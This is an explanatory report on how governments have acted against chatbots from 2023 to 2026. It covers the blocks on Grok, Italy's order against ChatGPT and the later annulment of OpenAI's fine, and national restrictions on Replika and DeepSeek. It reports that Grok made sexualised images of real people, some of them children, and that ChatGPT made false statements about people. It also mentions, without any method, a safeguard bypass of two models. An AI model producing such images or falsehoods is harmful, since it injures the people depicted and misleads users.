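# National bans and platform-law referrals as enforcement against misbehaving chatbots

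## What can a government do when a chatbot misbehaves?

In January 2026, some governments blocked the chatbot Grok and others opened investigations into it over the same conduct. Grok is made by xAI, one of Elon Musk's companies, and many people use it inside X, Musk's social network. At users' request, it altered photographs of real people to show women in bikinis or sexual poses, and some of the images involved children. Indonesia cut off access on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, the first two countries to do so (Ng and Tarigan, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, 2026). Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January but left Grok online. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under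 the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Malaysia lifted its block on Grok within the month, after X added safeguards, and the Philippines announced that it would lift its own block, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). The investigations have been slower. Earlier in January, the Commission told X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes* (2026). On 3 December 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, by the legal researcher Vergnolle (2026), still treated the Commission's case as unresolved.

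Governments have acted against chatbots since February 2023, mostly under existing laws on data protection, pornography, consumer protection, government purchasing and weapons exports. Rules written specifically for AI came later. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, for example, took effect in the first week of December 2026.

### What governments complain about

The complaints fall into four kinds, though one case can involve several. The complaint about Grok was that it produced harmful or illegal output in response to users' requests. Indonesia cited its anti-pornography laws, and Ofcom said some of the images might be child sexual abuse material.

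Complaints about unlawful handling of personal data concern the data a developer collects. Companies train chatbots on enormous quantities of text, much of it about real people, and also collect what users type. In March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT and had not told people what it was doing with their data. Liguori and Foco (2023) set out the findings in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*.

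Foreign access to data is a security complaint, usually made against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose app became the most downloaded in the United States in late January 2025. American officials began restricting it within weeks, and *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) compared their concerns with those behind earlier rules against Huawei's telecommunications equipment. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later explained the reasoning in more detail, according to *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026). DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the state has broad legal authority to access private companies' systems, so an official who pastes a document into the chatbot may be sending it to the Chinese government. DHS also feared that the models might contain malware.

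In the earliest case, in February 2023, the Garante restricted Replika in Italy, citing danger to minors. Replika is an AI "companion" from the San Francisco company Luka. Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* quoted the authority's objection that the app asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block even those who said they were underage.

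Authorities often invoke laws that only indirectly address what upset people. According to IAPP's *Italy’s DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children’s privacy concerns*, the Garante pursued Replika's risk to children under an article of the EU's data protection law. It took a similar approach to ChatGPT, and two of its four findings against OpenAI were essentially about the chatbot's output. It treated false statements about people as a breach of the duty to keep personal data accurate, and the possibility of unsuitable answers to children as a failure to check ages. Poland's data protection authority opened an investigation after a security researcher complained that ChatGPT had made up details of his life. In the United States, Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging deceptive and harmful practices. The suit asks a court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop the company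 from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, places the suit under the states' consumer-protection powers.

Authorities do this because they can use only the powers they have, but the law they choose also limits what they can ask for. The German broadcaster DW reported that before ChatGPT returned to Italy in April 2023, OpenAI explained more fully how it used data and gave people ways to opt out, which are both data protection remedies. A chatbot that invents a court ruling or explains how to build a weapon may be doing something worse, but a data protection authority cannot act against it unless personal data are involved.

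### The two European laws that come up most

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Whoever uses such data needs a legal ground for it, must tell people about it and must keep the data accurate. Each member state has an authority that enforces the regulation, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Under the "one-stop-shop" rule, the authority in the member state where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when Italy acted in 2023. It set up an Irish company in February 2024, which made the Irish Data Protection Commission the lead authority, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) explains. Italy's authority, the Garante, later fined OpenAI €15 million, in a decision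 that Chiara (2025) dates to 2 November 2024. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI’s €15M fine and it wasn’t even close* (2026).

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out the duties of online intermediaries, platforms and search engines towards illegal content and wider risks. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them as very large online platforms or search engines. Each year, these services must analyse the serious risks they create, in a systemic risk assessment, and act on the findings. The Commission is pursuing its case over Grok through X, which has been designated. ChatGPT was designated as a search engine on 31 August 2026 and must meet the extra duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's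 *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, attribute the designation to ChatGPT's ability to search the web.

In a DSA case, the Commission opens formal proceedings, publishes preliminary findings, hears the company's reply and then decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. This can take years. In a case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and published preliminary findings on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

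### The tools, and who has to carry them out

A measure against a chatbot depends on its legal basis, who orders it and who has to carry it out. The last of these matters a good deal in practice because the developer may be on another continent and may refuse to comply, whereas an internet provider, an app store or a host platform (X, in Grok's case) may have a local office and something to lose.

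In a national block, a government makes a chatbot, or part of it, unavailable to the public in its country, as Indonesia did with Grok. A ministry or communications regulator typically gives the order and internet providers carry it out, so a block can work without the developer's consent. Governments may still ask the developer to make changes first. Before restricting access, Malaysia's regulator sent X and xAI notices demanding stronger safeguards. It described the restriction as a preventive step while the legal process continued.

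A government-device ban forbids a chatbot on official devices or networks but leaves the public free to use it. The DHS order that civilian agencies remove DeepSeek left private computers and personal use untouched, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, though many reports called it a US ban. The order also applies to contractors and subcontractors, bars future purchases, and covers any technology built with the help of DeepSeek's models, which agencies may have trouble tracing. It is dated 24 July 2026, but the press reported it only in October, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026).

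A government that makes such a rule is acting much like any employer, and it need not show that the developer broke a law. The chatbot doesn't have to be Chinese, either. From 26 October 2026, Sweden's government offices barred staff from the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude, which is made by the American company Anthropic, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026) adds that the offices had already blocked DeepSeek, that Microsoft's Copilot remained available, and that some employees could still reach ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform. The offices' head of digitalisation objected to AI services whose developers had no formal agreement with the offices, which is a complaint more about contracts than about the chatbots' behaviour.

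A processing limitation is an order by a data protection authority to stop handling personal data. It does not ban the service, but a chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type, so compliance may mean going offline. The standard example is the order that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued against OpenAI on 30 March 2023. OpenAI complied by geoblocking, which is a provider's own refusal to offer a service or function to users who appear to be in a given country. What people remember as Italy's ban on ChatGPT was therefore an order from the Garante to stop processing data, followed by OpenAI's decision to block access from Italy. The limitation was also temporary. In *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, the Garante offered to lift it if OpenAI made certain changes by the end of the month.

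Such an order is much weaker against a developer that rejects the authority's jurisdiction. When the Garante questioned the companies behind DeepSeek in January 2025, they answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to the Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The authority imposed a processing limitation the same day.

An authority that wants a court order must first persuade a judge. Florida, for example, requested an injunction against OpenAI on 28 September 2026. If the court grants it, OpenAI might change ChatGPT everywhere or geoblock some functions in Florida alone. Courts can also bind third parties. According to Engadget's *UK regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X over CSAM scandal*, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site in the UK, or to stop payment firms and advertisers from dealing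 with it. Sometimes the application alone is enough to make a company change its behaviour. In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

In a referral, one authority asks another authority or a platform to act against a chatbot under platform law, and the recipient decides whether to do so. For example, in June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the DSA.

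The US government used a different kind of measure in June 2026, when it placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic then shut off access to both, as Masnick (2026) reported on the blog Techdirt.

### Main actions, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Who acted | Chatbot or model | Action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
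| February 2023 | Garante (Italy) | Replika | Processing limitation over risks to minors | IAPP |
| 30 March 2023 | Garante | ChatGPT | Processing limitation; OpenAI geoblocks Italy | Liguori and Foco |
| 28 April 2023 | OpenAI | ChatGPT | Service returns to Italy | DW |
| August 2024 | Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | Grok | Court application over training data | Cross-Border Data Forum |
| 2 November 2024 | Garante | ChatGPT | €15 million fine on OpenAI | Chiara |
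| 30 January 2025 | Garante | DeepSeek | Processing limitation, still in force in March 2026 | Garante; Cross-Border Data Forum |
| By mid-February 2025 | US federal and state bodies | DeepSeek | First restrictions on official use | Inside Global Tech |
| June 2025 | Data protection commissioner (Berlin) | DeepSeek | Referral to Apple and Google | The commissioner's announcement |
| 10 January 2026 | Indonesia | Grok | National block over sexualised images | Ng and Tarigan |
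| 11 January 2026 | Malaysia | Grok | National block, lifted the same month | Ng and Tarigan; The Herald |
| 12 January 2026 | Ofcom (UK) | Grok | Investigation of X | Ng and Tarigan |
| January 2026 | Philippines | Grok | National block; return announced the same month | The Herald |
| 26 January 2026 | European Commission | Grok | DSA investigation of X, open in December 2026 | European Commission; Vergnolle |
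| 18 March 2026 | Court of Rome | ChatGPT | Fine on OpenAI annulled | PPC Land |
| June 2026 | US government | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Export controls; Anthropic shuts off access | Masnick |
| 24 July 2026 | DHS (US) | DeepSeek | Government-device ban for civilian agencies | EconoTimes |
| 31 August 2026 | European Commission | ChatGPT | Designation under the DSA | European Commission |
| 28 September 2026 | Florida's attorney general | ChatGPT | Request for an injunction | Scribner |
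| 26 October 2026 | Sweden's government offices | ChatGPT, Claude | Government-device ban on browser versions | Euronews |

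## What did Italy's suspension of ChatGPT achieve, and why was the later fine annulled?

On 20 March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations over about nine hours. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some subscribers to the paid version. Up to 440 of these subscribers were in Italy, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali later fined OpenAI. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library and fixed it the same day. The Garante learned of it from the press and opened an investigation.

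On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order, which its board ratified on 8 April. Liguori and Foco list the GDPR articles behind the order's four complaints: Article 13 for the missing notice to people whose data OpenAI collected, Article 6 for the lack of a legal basis for training, Article 5 for false statements about people, and Articles 8 and 25 for the absence of checks to enforce the minimum age of 13 in OpenAI's terms. The leak prompted the investigation but was not one of the four complaints, and the Garante did not formally accuse OpenAI of failing to report it until January 2024.

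The order was two pages long and based on preliminary findings, according to *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing operations* (2023), an account of the case by the law firm Clifford Chance. The missing age checks were a major reason for acting at once. The Garante insisted that it had not forbidden ChatGPT to operate in Italy, only to process personal data there until the service complied with the GDPR. In practice, OpenAI could hardly run ChatGPT without processing personal data. The order took effect immediately, but new notices, forms and age checks would take weeks, and OpenAI risked a fine if it ignored the order. It could have gone to court within 60 days. Instead, it blocked access from Italy and wrote to the Garante on 3 April to ask for a meeting, which took place by video two days later.

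Geoblocking dealt with only part of the order, which covered everyone in Italy whose data OpenAI processed, including people who had never used ChatGPT. Text about them was already in the training data, and users in other countries could still ask about them. The Garante then focused on what OpenAI told people and what choices it gave them, and did not demand that OpenAI retrain or withdraw its models.

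### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's data protection authority, set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the processing limitation once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April; the other two had later deadlines. The Garante's fine decision records OpenAI's replies, and *Italian ban on AI chatbot lifted*, by the law firm Freshfields, lists the early changes.

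| Condition | What OpenAI had changed by 28 April 2023 | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how their data help train the models and what rights they have | Published a notice for people in the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK and Switzerland | Revised its privacy policy again in December 2023 |
| 2. Let people, including non-users, object to training on data obtained from third parties | Put an objection form online for the same countries | Confirmed in 2024 that non-users had no such option before the Garante acted |
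| 3. Let people have false data about them corrected or, where that is impossible, erased | Offered erasure and said that correction was not yet technically possible | By November 2023, corrected errors where it could and otherwise kept the person's details out of answers |
| 4. Show the notice to new users before they sign up and to existing users on their return | Added links to the login and sign-up pages, and a "Welcome back, Italy!" page | No further step required |
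| 5. Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest | The Garante sent the question of whether this basis is valid to Ireland |
| 6. Let users object to training on their own chats | Offered a form and a setting that turned off chat history | No further step required |
| 7. Add an age gate that shuts out minors by their stated age | Refused under-13s, but admitted those aged 13 to 17 who said that a parent had agreed | Stricter checks followed under condition 8 |
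| 8. Submit a plan for real age checks by 31 May and start them by 30 September | Not yet due | Listed options on 31 May and chose an outside company on 29 September |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante | Not yet due | Placed items in newspapers without agreement; never ran a campaign that the Garante accepted |

Legitimate interest, the basis OpenAI chose under the fifth condition, allows a company to use personal data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh its reasons. People can object to this use, which is why the sixth condition mattered.

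ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks. The Garante said it was satisfied with the first set of measures, although one fell short of its order. The order required an age gate that shut out everyone who gave an age under 18, but OpenAI let in teenagers who said a parent had consented. The Garante kept its investigation open.

The eighth condition produced a more serious age check, but only for Italy. OpenAI first listed five possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system, and the Garante told it to choose for itself. OpenAI hired Yoti, an age-verification company. By November 2023 users could take a selfie for software to estimate their age, scan an identity document, or authorise a very small payment on a credit card in their own name. Yoti gave OpenAI only the result and a session number.

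The ninth condition, a public information campaign, went badly. On 15 May *La Repubblica* ran an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and OpenAI bought space in that newspaper and in *La Stampa*. It also put up a web page and proposed to make a video with the Garante. OpenAI had not agreed any of this with the authority, which objected strongly three days later. OpenAI then offered to arrange messages on television and radio. In June the Garante judged the plans unlikely to reach enough people and refused to lend its logo. OpenAI later described the episode as a misunderstanding and pointed out that it had no marketing department at the time. The campaign mattered because it was the only measure that would have reached people who had never visited OpenAI's website and did not know that their data were involved.

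### The fine of €15 million

The Garante brought formal charges on 26 January 2024, held a hearing in April and adopted its decision on 2 November. It announced the fine on 20 December. The Garante found five infringements:

- OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 leak to the Garante within 72 hours. It had told the Irish authority instead, on 23 March, a day before its Irish company existed.
- It could not show that it had settled on a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The earliest draft of its assessment dated from 24 February 2023.
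- Its privacy policy was available only in English, did not make clear to users that their chats could train the models, and told non-users nothing.
- It had no means of checking ages or of confirming that a parent had agreed.
- It had not run the information campaign as ordered.

OpenAI contested most of this. It said it had published some 170 posts, papers and articles about its research since 2016, but the Garante replied that ordinary people had no reason to look for them. OpenAI also argued that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and started to use it as a service. The Garante held that a company offers a service when it makes it available, even if the response surprises it. The Garante dropped one charge, under the article on children's consent, because OpenAI relied on a contract with its users rather than on consent.

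The Garante penalised OpenAI for being unable to prove that it had chosen a legal basis in time. It did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training a chatbot on personal data, and referred that question to Ireland. It also referred the issue of false statements about people, on the ground that the problem was ongoing. So before any court was involved, the Garante had already handed Ireland the two questions that most directly affect how developers build chatbots.

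When setting the fine, the Garante rated the failure to report the leak as minor, but it rated the failed campaign and the three linked infringements on legal basis, information and age checks as serious. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and its training data might include information about almost anyone in the country. The Garante gave OpenAI credit for the changes it had made since. It also ordered a new six-month information campaign.

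OpenAI appealed to the Court of Rome, which automatically suspended the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, which it did in May. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision.

### Why the court annulled it

The central question in the dispute was when Ireland took over. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak and six days before the emergency order. On 15 February 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission notified OpenAI that it recognised the subsidiary as the company's establishment in the EU. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), gives both dates. The February 2024 date is when the subsidiary was recognised, although Cross-Border Data Forum and one passage of the judgment describe it as the date the subsidiary was created. The Garante and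 the court both treated recognition as the decisive date. Recognition came 20 days after the Garante had brought its charges and almost nine months before the Garante imposed the fine.

The one-stop-shop applies only to companies with an establishment in the EU. OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act on its own territory. Nobody disputed that the Garante's case had started lawfully, but the regulation does not specify what happens when a company acquires an establishment during a case.

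Both sides therefore relied on Opinion 8/2019 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the EU's national authorities coordinate their work. The opinion deals with changes to a company's main or only establishment. The Board wrote that if a company sets up such an establishment in the EEA while a case is pending, the authority handling the case must transfer it to the new lead authority.

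The Garante argued that this applied only to infringements that were continuing or consisted of a series of similar acts over time. The Board had written that the questions before it mainly concerned such infringements. On the Garante's view, an infringement that ended before 15 February 2024 belonged to the authority that was competent when it happened. The failure to report the leak, for example, was complete when the 72-hour deadline passed on 23 March 2023. The Garante also invoked an Italian legal principle that the law in force at the time of an act governs that act. It kept the completed infringements and sent the continuing ones to the Irish authority.

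The judge, Damiana Colla, rejected this. She read the Board's "mainly" as not meaning "only", and thought it had referred to long-running infringements because a company's establishment is more likely to change while one of those is under investigation. The authority's final decision fixes competence, she held, and a change of establishment before then moves the case. The principle about the law in force was irrelevant because the GDPR had applied throughout and only the facts had changed. She also noted that other national authorities with cases against OpenAI had handed their files to Ireland.

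Her most practical objection was that, under the Garante's test, someone would have to analyse an infringement and decide whether it was finished before knowing which authority may judge it. For example, the Garante treated the missing age checks as an infringement completed on 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched, but when it weighed the seriousness of the case, it described the same conduct as lasting until 30 March 2023. A different authority could easily have called that a continuing infringement, and two authorities might then have claimed the case, or neither.

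The ruling also has weak points. The judge acknowledged that the Board's opinion is not binding law, yet much of her reasoning depends on one adverb in it. A Board taskforce wrote in a 2024 report on ChatGPT that authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing infringements, and this wording allows for the Garante's distinction. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, accepts that the Garante's position had its own logic. The judge made each side bear its own costs, partly because the questions were new.

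The ruling also lets a company under investigation move its case to another country up to the day of the decision. The Board's opinion offers some protection against abuse because it requires an establishment to be real and lasting. OpenAI said it had been preparing the Irish company before the leak, and the court made no finding about its motives (PPC Land, 2026).

The GDPR lets a national authority act in some cases even when another country's authority has the lead. The national authority may handle a matter that affects people only in its own country, take urgent provisional measures, or take a case that the lead authority declines. The judge found that none of these exceptions applied to the fine.

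The judge annulled the fine on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante had no power to impose it. Because that ground decided the appeal, she left the other nine undecided, including OpenAI's challenges to each infringement and to the size of the fine. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed this out after the court's reasons became public on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). WSGR, the American law firm that represented OpenAI, announced that its client had prevailed in a landmark case, although the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

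The Garante said in March 2026 that it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons. On its website, it has marked the text of its decision as "temporarily removed" because of the judgment. In June, ADVANT Nctm wrote that the Italian part of the case was over "for now" and presumed that the Irish authority would take up the alleged infringements. As of December 2026, there is no known appeal and no known Irish decision on the allegations.

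Outside the EU, Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation into ChatGPT on 4 April 2023, days after the Italian order. Canadian regulators concluded in May 2026 that OpenAI had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, according to PPC Land.

### Replika, where the harm was closer to the centre

On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before its order against OpenAI, the Garante used the same power against Replika. Luka, the developer, presented the chatbot as a virtual friend that could improve a user's mood, and the Garante feared it might harm children and emotionally fragile adults. Users had complained in app-store reviews of sexually inappropriate replies. In the ChatGPT case, unsuitable answers to children were one of several concerns, and most of the conditions were about training data.

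In May 2025 the Garante announced a fine of €5 million against Luka. Although the case was about emotional harm, the fine rested on infringements much like OpenAI's: Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had not checked ages when the Garante first intervened. The Garante judged that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

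The argument that defeated the OpenAI fine would help Luka only if Luka had also gained an establishment elsewhere in the EU before the Garante's decision. Under the Court of Rome's reasoning, a developer outside the EU is exposed to every national authority until it opens an office in, for example, Dublin, after which it deals mainly with the Irish authority.

### Noise, or pressure that worked?

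Cross-Border Data Forum makes the case for both views. The sceptical view is that the European response to ChatGPT produced a lot of activity but few results. In spring 2023 authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations or received complaints, and in April the EDPB set up its ChatGPT taskforce to coordinate them. The taskforce's May 2024 report offered only preliminary views because the investigations were still under way.

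The taskforce observed that OpenAI trains its models to produce text, not necessarily correct information, but that people are likely to believe the answers. It said OpenAI should therefore warn users plainly, but that a warning does not release the company from its duty to keep personal data accurate. The taskforce did not settle how accurate a chatbot has to be. By March 2026, only the Garante had issued a final decision on the months around ChatGPT's launch, and the Court of Rome had just annulled it.

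Handing everything to Ireland may not help. PPC Land argues that the one-stop-shop gives companies a reason to base themselves where the authority is overloaded or slow. It cites a claim by noyb, a privacy campaign group, that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies. Many of those fines were under appeal, so the figure reflects the courts as much as the regulator, but a company weighing the risk of breaking the rules will still care about what it actually has to pay.

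The other view is that the pressure worked and the fine hardly mattered. OpenAI made its main changes within a month, while the fine was still a distant possibility, and extended most of them well beyond Italy. In 2024 it told the Garante that the authority's instructions had helped it improve how its models handled personal data. Clifford Chance described the Garante's method as stopping the processing first and investigating later, and considered this an effective way to get a company to talk.

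The evidence for this view is strongest for the objection form for non-users, because OpenAI confirmed that it introduced the form after the Garante intervened. The Italian age checks also came directly from the order. However, OpenAI had already created a form in February 2023 for users who did not want their chats used for training, and had begun work on its legal assessment in January. The order probably made these measures more visible and sped them up, but OpenAI might well have taken them without it.

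Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that the European investigations contributed to OpenAI's decision to set up in the EU, and that it would not have done so voluntarily. The dates count against this, at least for the Italian order, because OpenAI incorporated its Irish company six days before the Garante acted.

Most of the changes were also to the service rather than the model itself. OpenAI added explanations, forms and an age gate, and could keep a person's details out of ChatGPT's answers on request. But it kept training on personal data from the web, and no European authority had approved or rejected its legal basis for doing so in a final decision in a case against it. Suspension also depends on the developer wanting to return to the market. OpenAI did, whereas the companies behind DeepSeek told the Garante that European law did not apply to them.

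The Court of Rome's judgment leaves the Garante's emergency power intact. OpenAI's appeal concerned only the fine and the second campaign, and the judge listed urgent provisional measures among the exceptions to the one-stop-shop rule. The Garante could therefore still order a developer based in Ireland to stop processing Italians' data if it could show urgency. Under the GDPR, such an order can last up to three months, about three times as long as ChatGPT was offline in Italy.

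## On what grounds have countries restricted DeepSeek?

In early 2025 Italy, South Korea and Australia restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in quite different ways, though newspapers reported that all three had banned it. Italy's Garante ordered DeepSeek's developer to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. South Korea's privacy commission persuaded the developer to suspend new downloads of its app for about ten weeks. Australia told officials to keep the chatbot off government devices. Ordinary people in all three countries could still use DeepSeek's website.

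### Italy's order and DeepSeek's reply

On 28 January 2025 the Garante wrote to the two companies that run the service, Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek. It asked what personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they kept the data on servers in China, according to its press release, *IA*. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR.

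The Garante confirmed that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores but found that the website still worked. Existing users could log in normally, though new users might have trouble registering, which DeepSeek blamed on large-scale attacks on its systems. The Garante therefore concluded that it had jurisdiction, because the GDPR also covers companies outside the EU that offer a service to people inside it. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so the one-stop-shop did not apply, and DeepSeek could not use the argument with which OpenAI later defeated its fine.

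The Garante issued its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), two days after its first letter. It found that:

- the companies' reply had left the main questions unanswered, in breach of their duty to cooperate;
- the privacy policy was incomplete and available only in English;
- the policy did not give a legal basis for each use of personal data;
- people could not properly exercise their rights without this information;
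- DeepSeek stored data in China without the safeguards that the GDPR requires;
- it had not appointed a representative in the EU.

Most of these findings concern missing information. Even the finding about China relied on DeepSeek's own privacy policy, and the Garante did not allege that anyone in China had misused the data. It also did not object to the chatbot's answers, although in 2023 it had treated ChatGPT's false statements about people as a breach of the GDPR.

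The processing limitation on DeepSeek was "definitive" and came with no conditions for lifting it, unlike the temporary limitation on OpenAI, for which the Garante soon set such conditions. "Definitive" seems to mean in practice that the order has no expiry date. The word is a little misleading, because the Garante acted urgently, before finishing its investigation, and reserved the right to decide otherwise later. The order was still in force in March 2026 and is not known to have been withdrawn as of December 2026.

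DeepSeek does not appear to be obeying the Garante's order. The best evidence comes from the Italian competition authority (AGCM), which investigated DeepSeek under consumer law. According to AGCM (2025), the web version had been accessible from Italy since 2 November 2023. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the Garante's order, AGCM's officials typed a greeting in Italian into the chatbot, and it replied in Italian.

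Ignoring the order can bring a fine and a criminal penalty, but DeepSeek has no offices outside China, and there is no known penalty so far. The Garante addressed the order only to the two companies and did not tell internet providers to block the site. DeepSeek had already removed the app from Italian app stores before the Garante issued the order. The order therefore seems to have changed very little for people in Italy.

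### South Korea's halt to downloads

DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea in January 2025, and the country's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) soon began inspecting it. New downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted an order temporarily banning DeepSeek* attributes this to a PIPC order, whereas IAPP wrote that DeepSeek withdrew voluntarily.

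The PIPC's statement of 17 February, which Fortune (2025) quoted, supports the second version. The commission "recommended" that DeepSeek suspend the service while it made improvements, and DeepSeek "accepted". The commission had already found problems by then, so DeepSeek was hardly acting on its own initiative.

Nam Seok, the PIPC's head of investigation, said he knew of no other country where DeepSeek had suspended its service voluntarily, and gave Italy as an example of a suspension by the authorities, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. However, the Italian documents show that DeepSeek itself had withdrawn the app in Italy.

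The halt was narrow. People who already had the app could keep using it, the website remained open, and anyone whose app-store account was set to another country could still download the app. The PIPC advised existing users not to enter personal information. It said it was still investigating whether DeepSeek did any harm, and that a full ban "could be controversial before its liability is officially determined", according to The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*. The Garante, by contrast, had declared DeepSeek's processing unlawful before completing its investigation.

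The PIPC adopted its findings on 23 April and published them the next day. DeepSeek had sent users' data to at least three companies in China and one in the United States, according to CADE's *Privacy violations*. One was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek had sent Volcano the text of users' prompts and details of their devices, networks and apps. MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had not asked users for proper consent or given them a way to opt out. DeepSeek said it had used the cloud service to deal with security weaknesses. It stopped sending prompts to Volcano on 10 April.

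The prompts matter more than the technical details because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. According to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, Nam said that DeepSeek's fault was sending data abroad without telling users or getting their permission. Nam pointed out that ChatGPT and other chatbots also send data abroad, and the PIPC did not object to foreign transfers as such.

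Other findings resembled the Garante's. The privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English and did not properly explain how DeepSeek deleted or protected data. DeepSeek said it did not collect data from children under 14, but it did not check ages at registration. It added an age check during the inspection.

The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek immediately delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. If DeepSeek accepted within ten days, the recommendations would have the same force as a correction order, and it would have to report what it had done (Radio Free Asia, *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). If it refused, the PIPC could open a formal investigation (Lee, *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea*, 2025). This procedure probably explains why some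 sources call the April measure a recommendation and others an order.

Downloads resumed on 28 April, when DeepSeek published a revised privacy policy with a Korean version. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the company had accepted the recommendations only in part, so it is uncertain how much of the package became binding.

The PIPC asked DeepSeek to delete only the prompts, though it could have asked for more. In an earlier case against the payment company Kakao Pay, it used an illegal transfer of data to China to justify the deletion of an AI model, according to IAPP. The inspection still led DeepSeek to stop the transfers to Volcano, add an age check and provide a privacy policy that Koreans could read, all within about three months. This was possible because DeepSeek was willing to cooperate. In February it admitted that it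 had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, whereas it had told the Garante that European law did not apply.

### Bans on government devices

On 31 January 2025, Texas governor Greg Abbott barred DeepSeek and several other Chinese apps from state-issued devices. In early February, Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government departments over security concerns and Australia barred it from all government devices, according to Benzinga Korea. New York governor Kathy Hochul announced a similar ban on 10 February. The Czech government followed on 9 July, after its cybersecurity agency warned that DeepSeek had to cooperate with the Chinese state and that this put users' data at risk.

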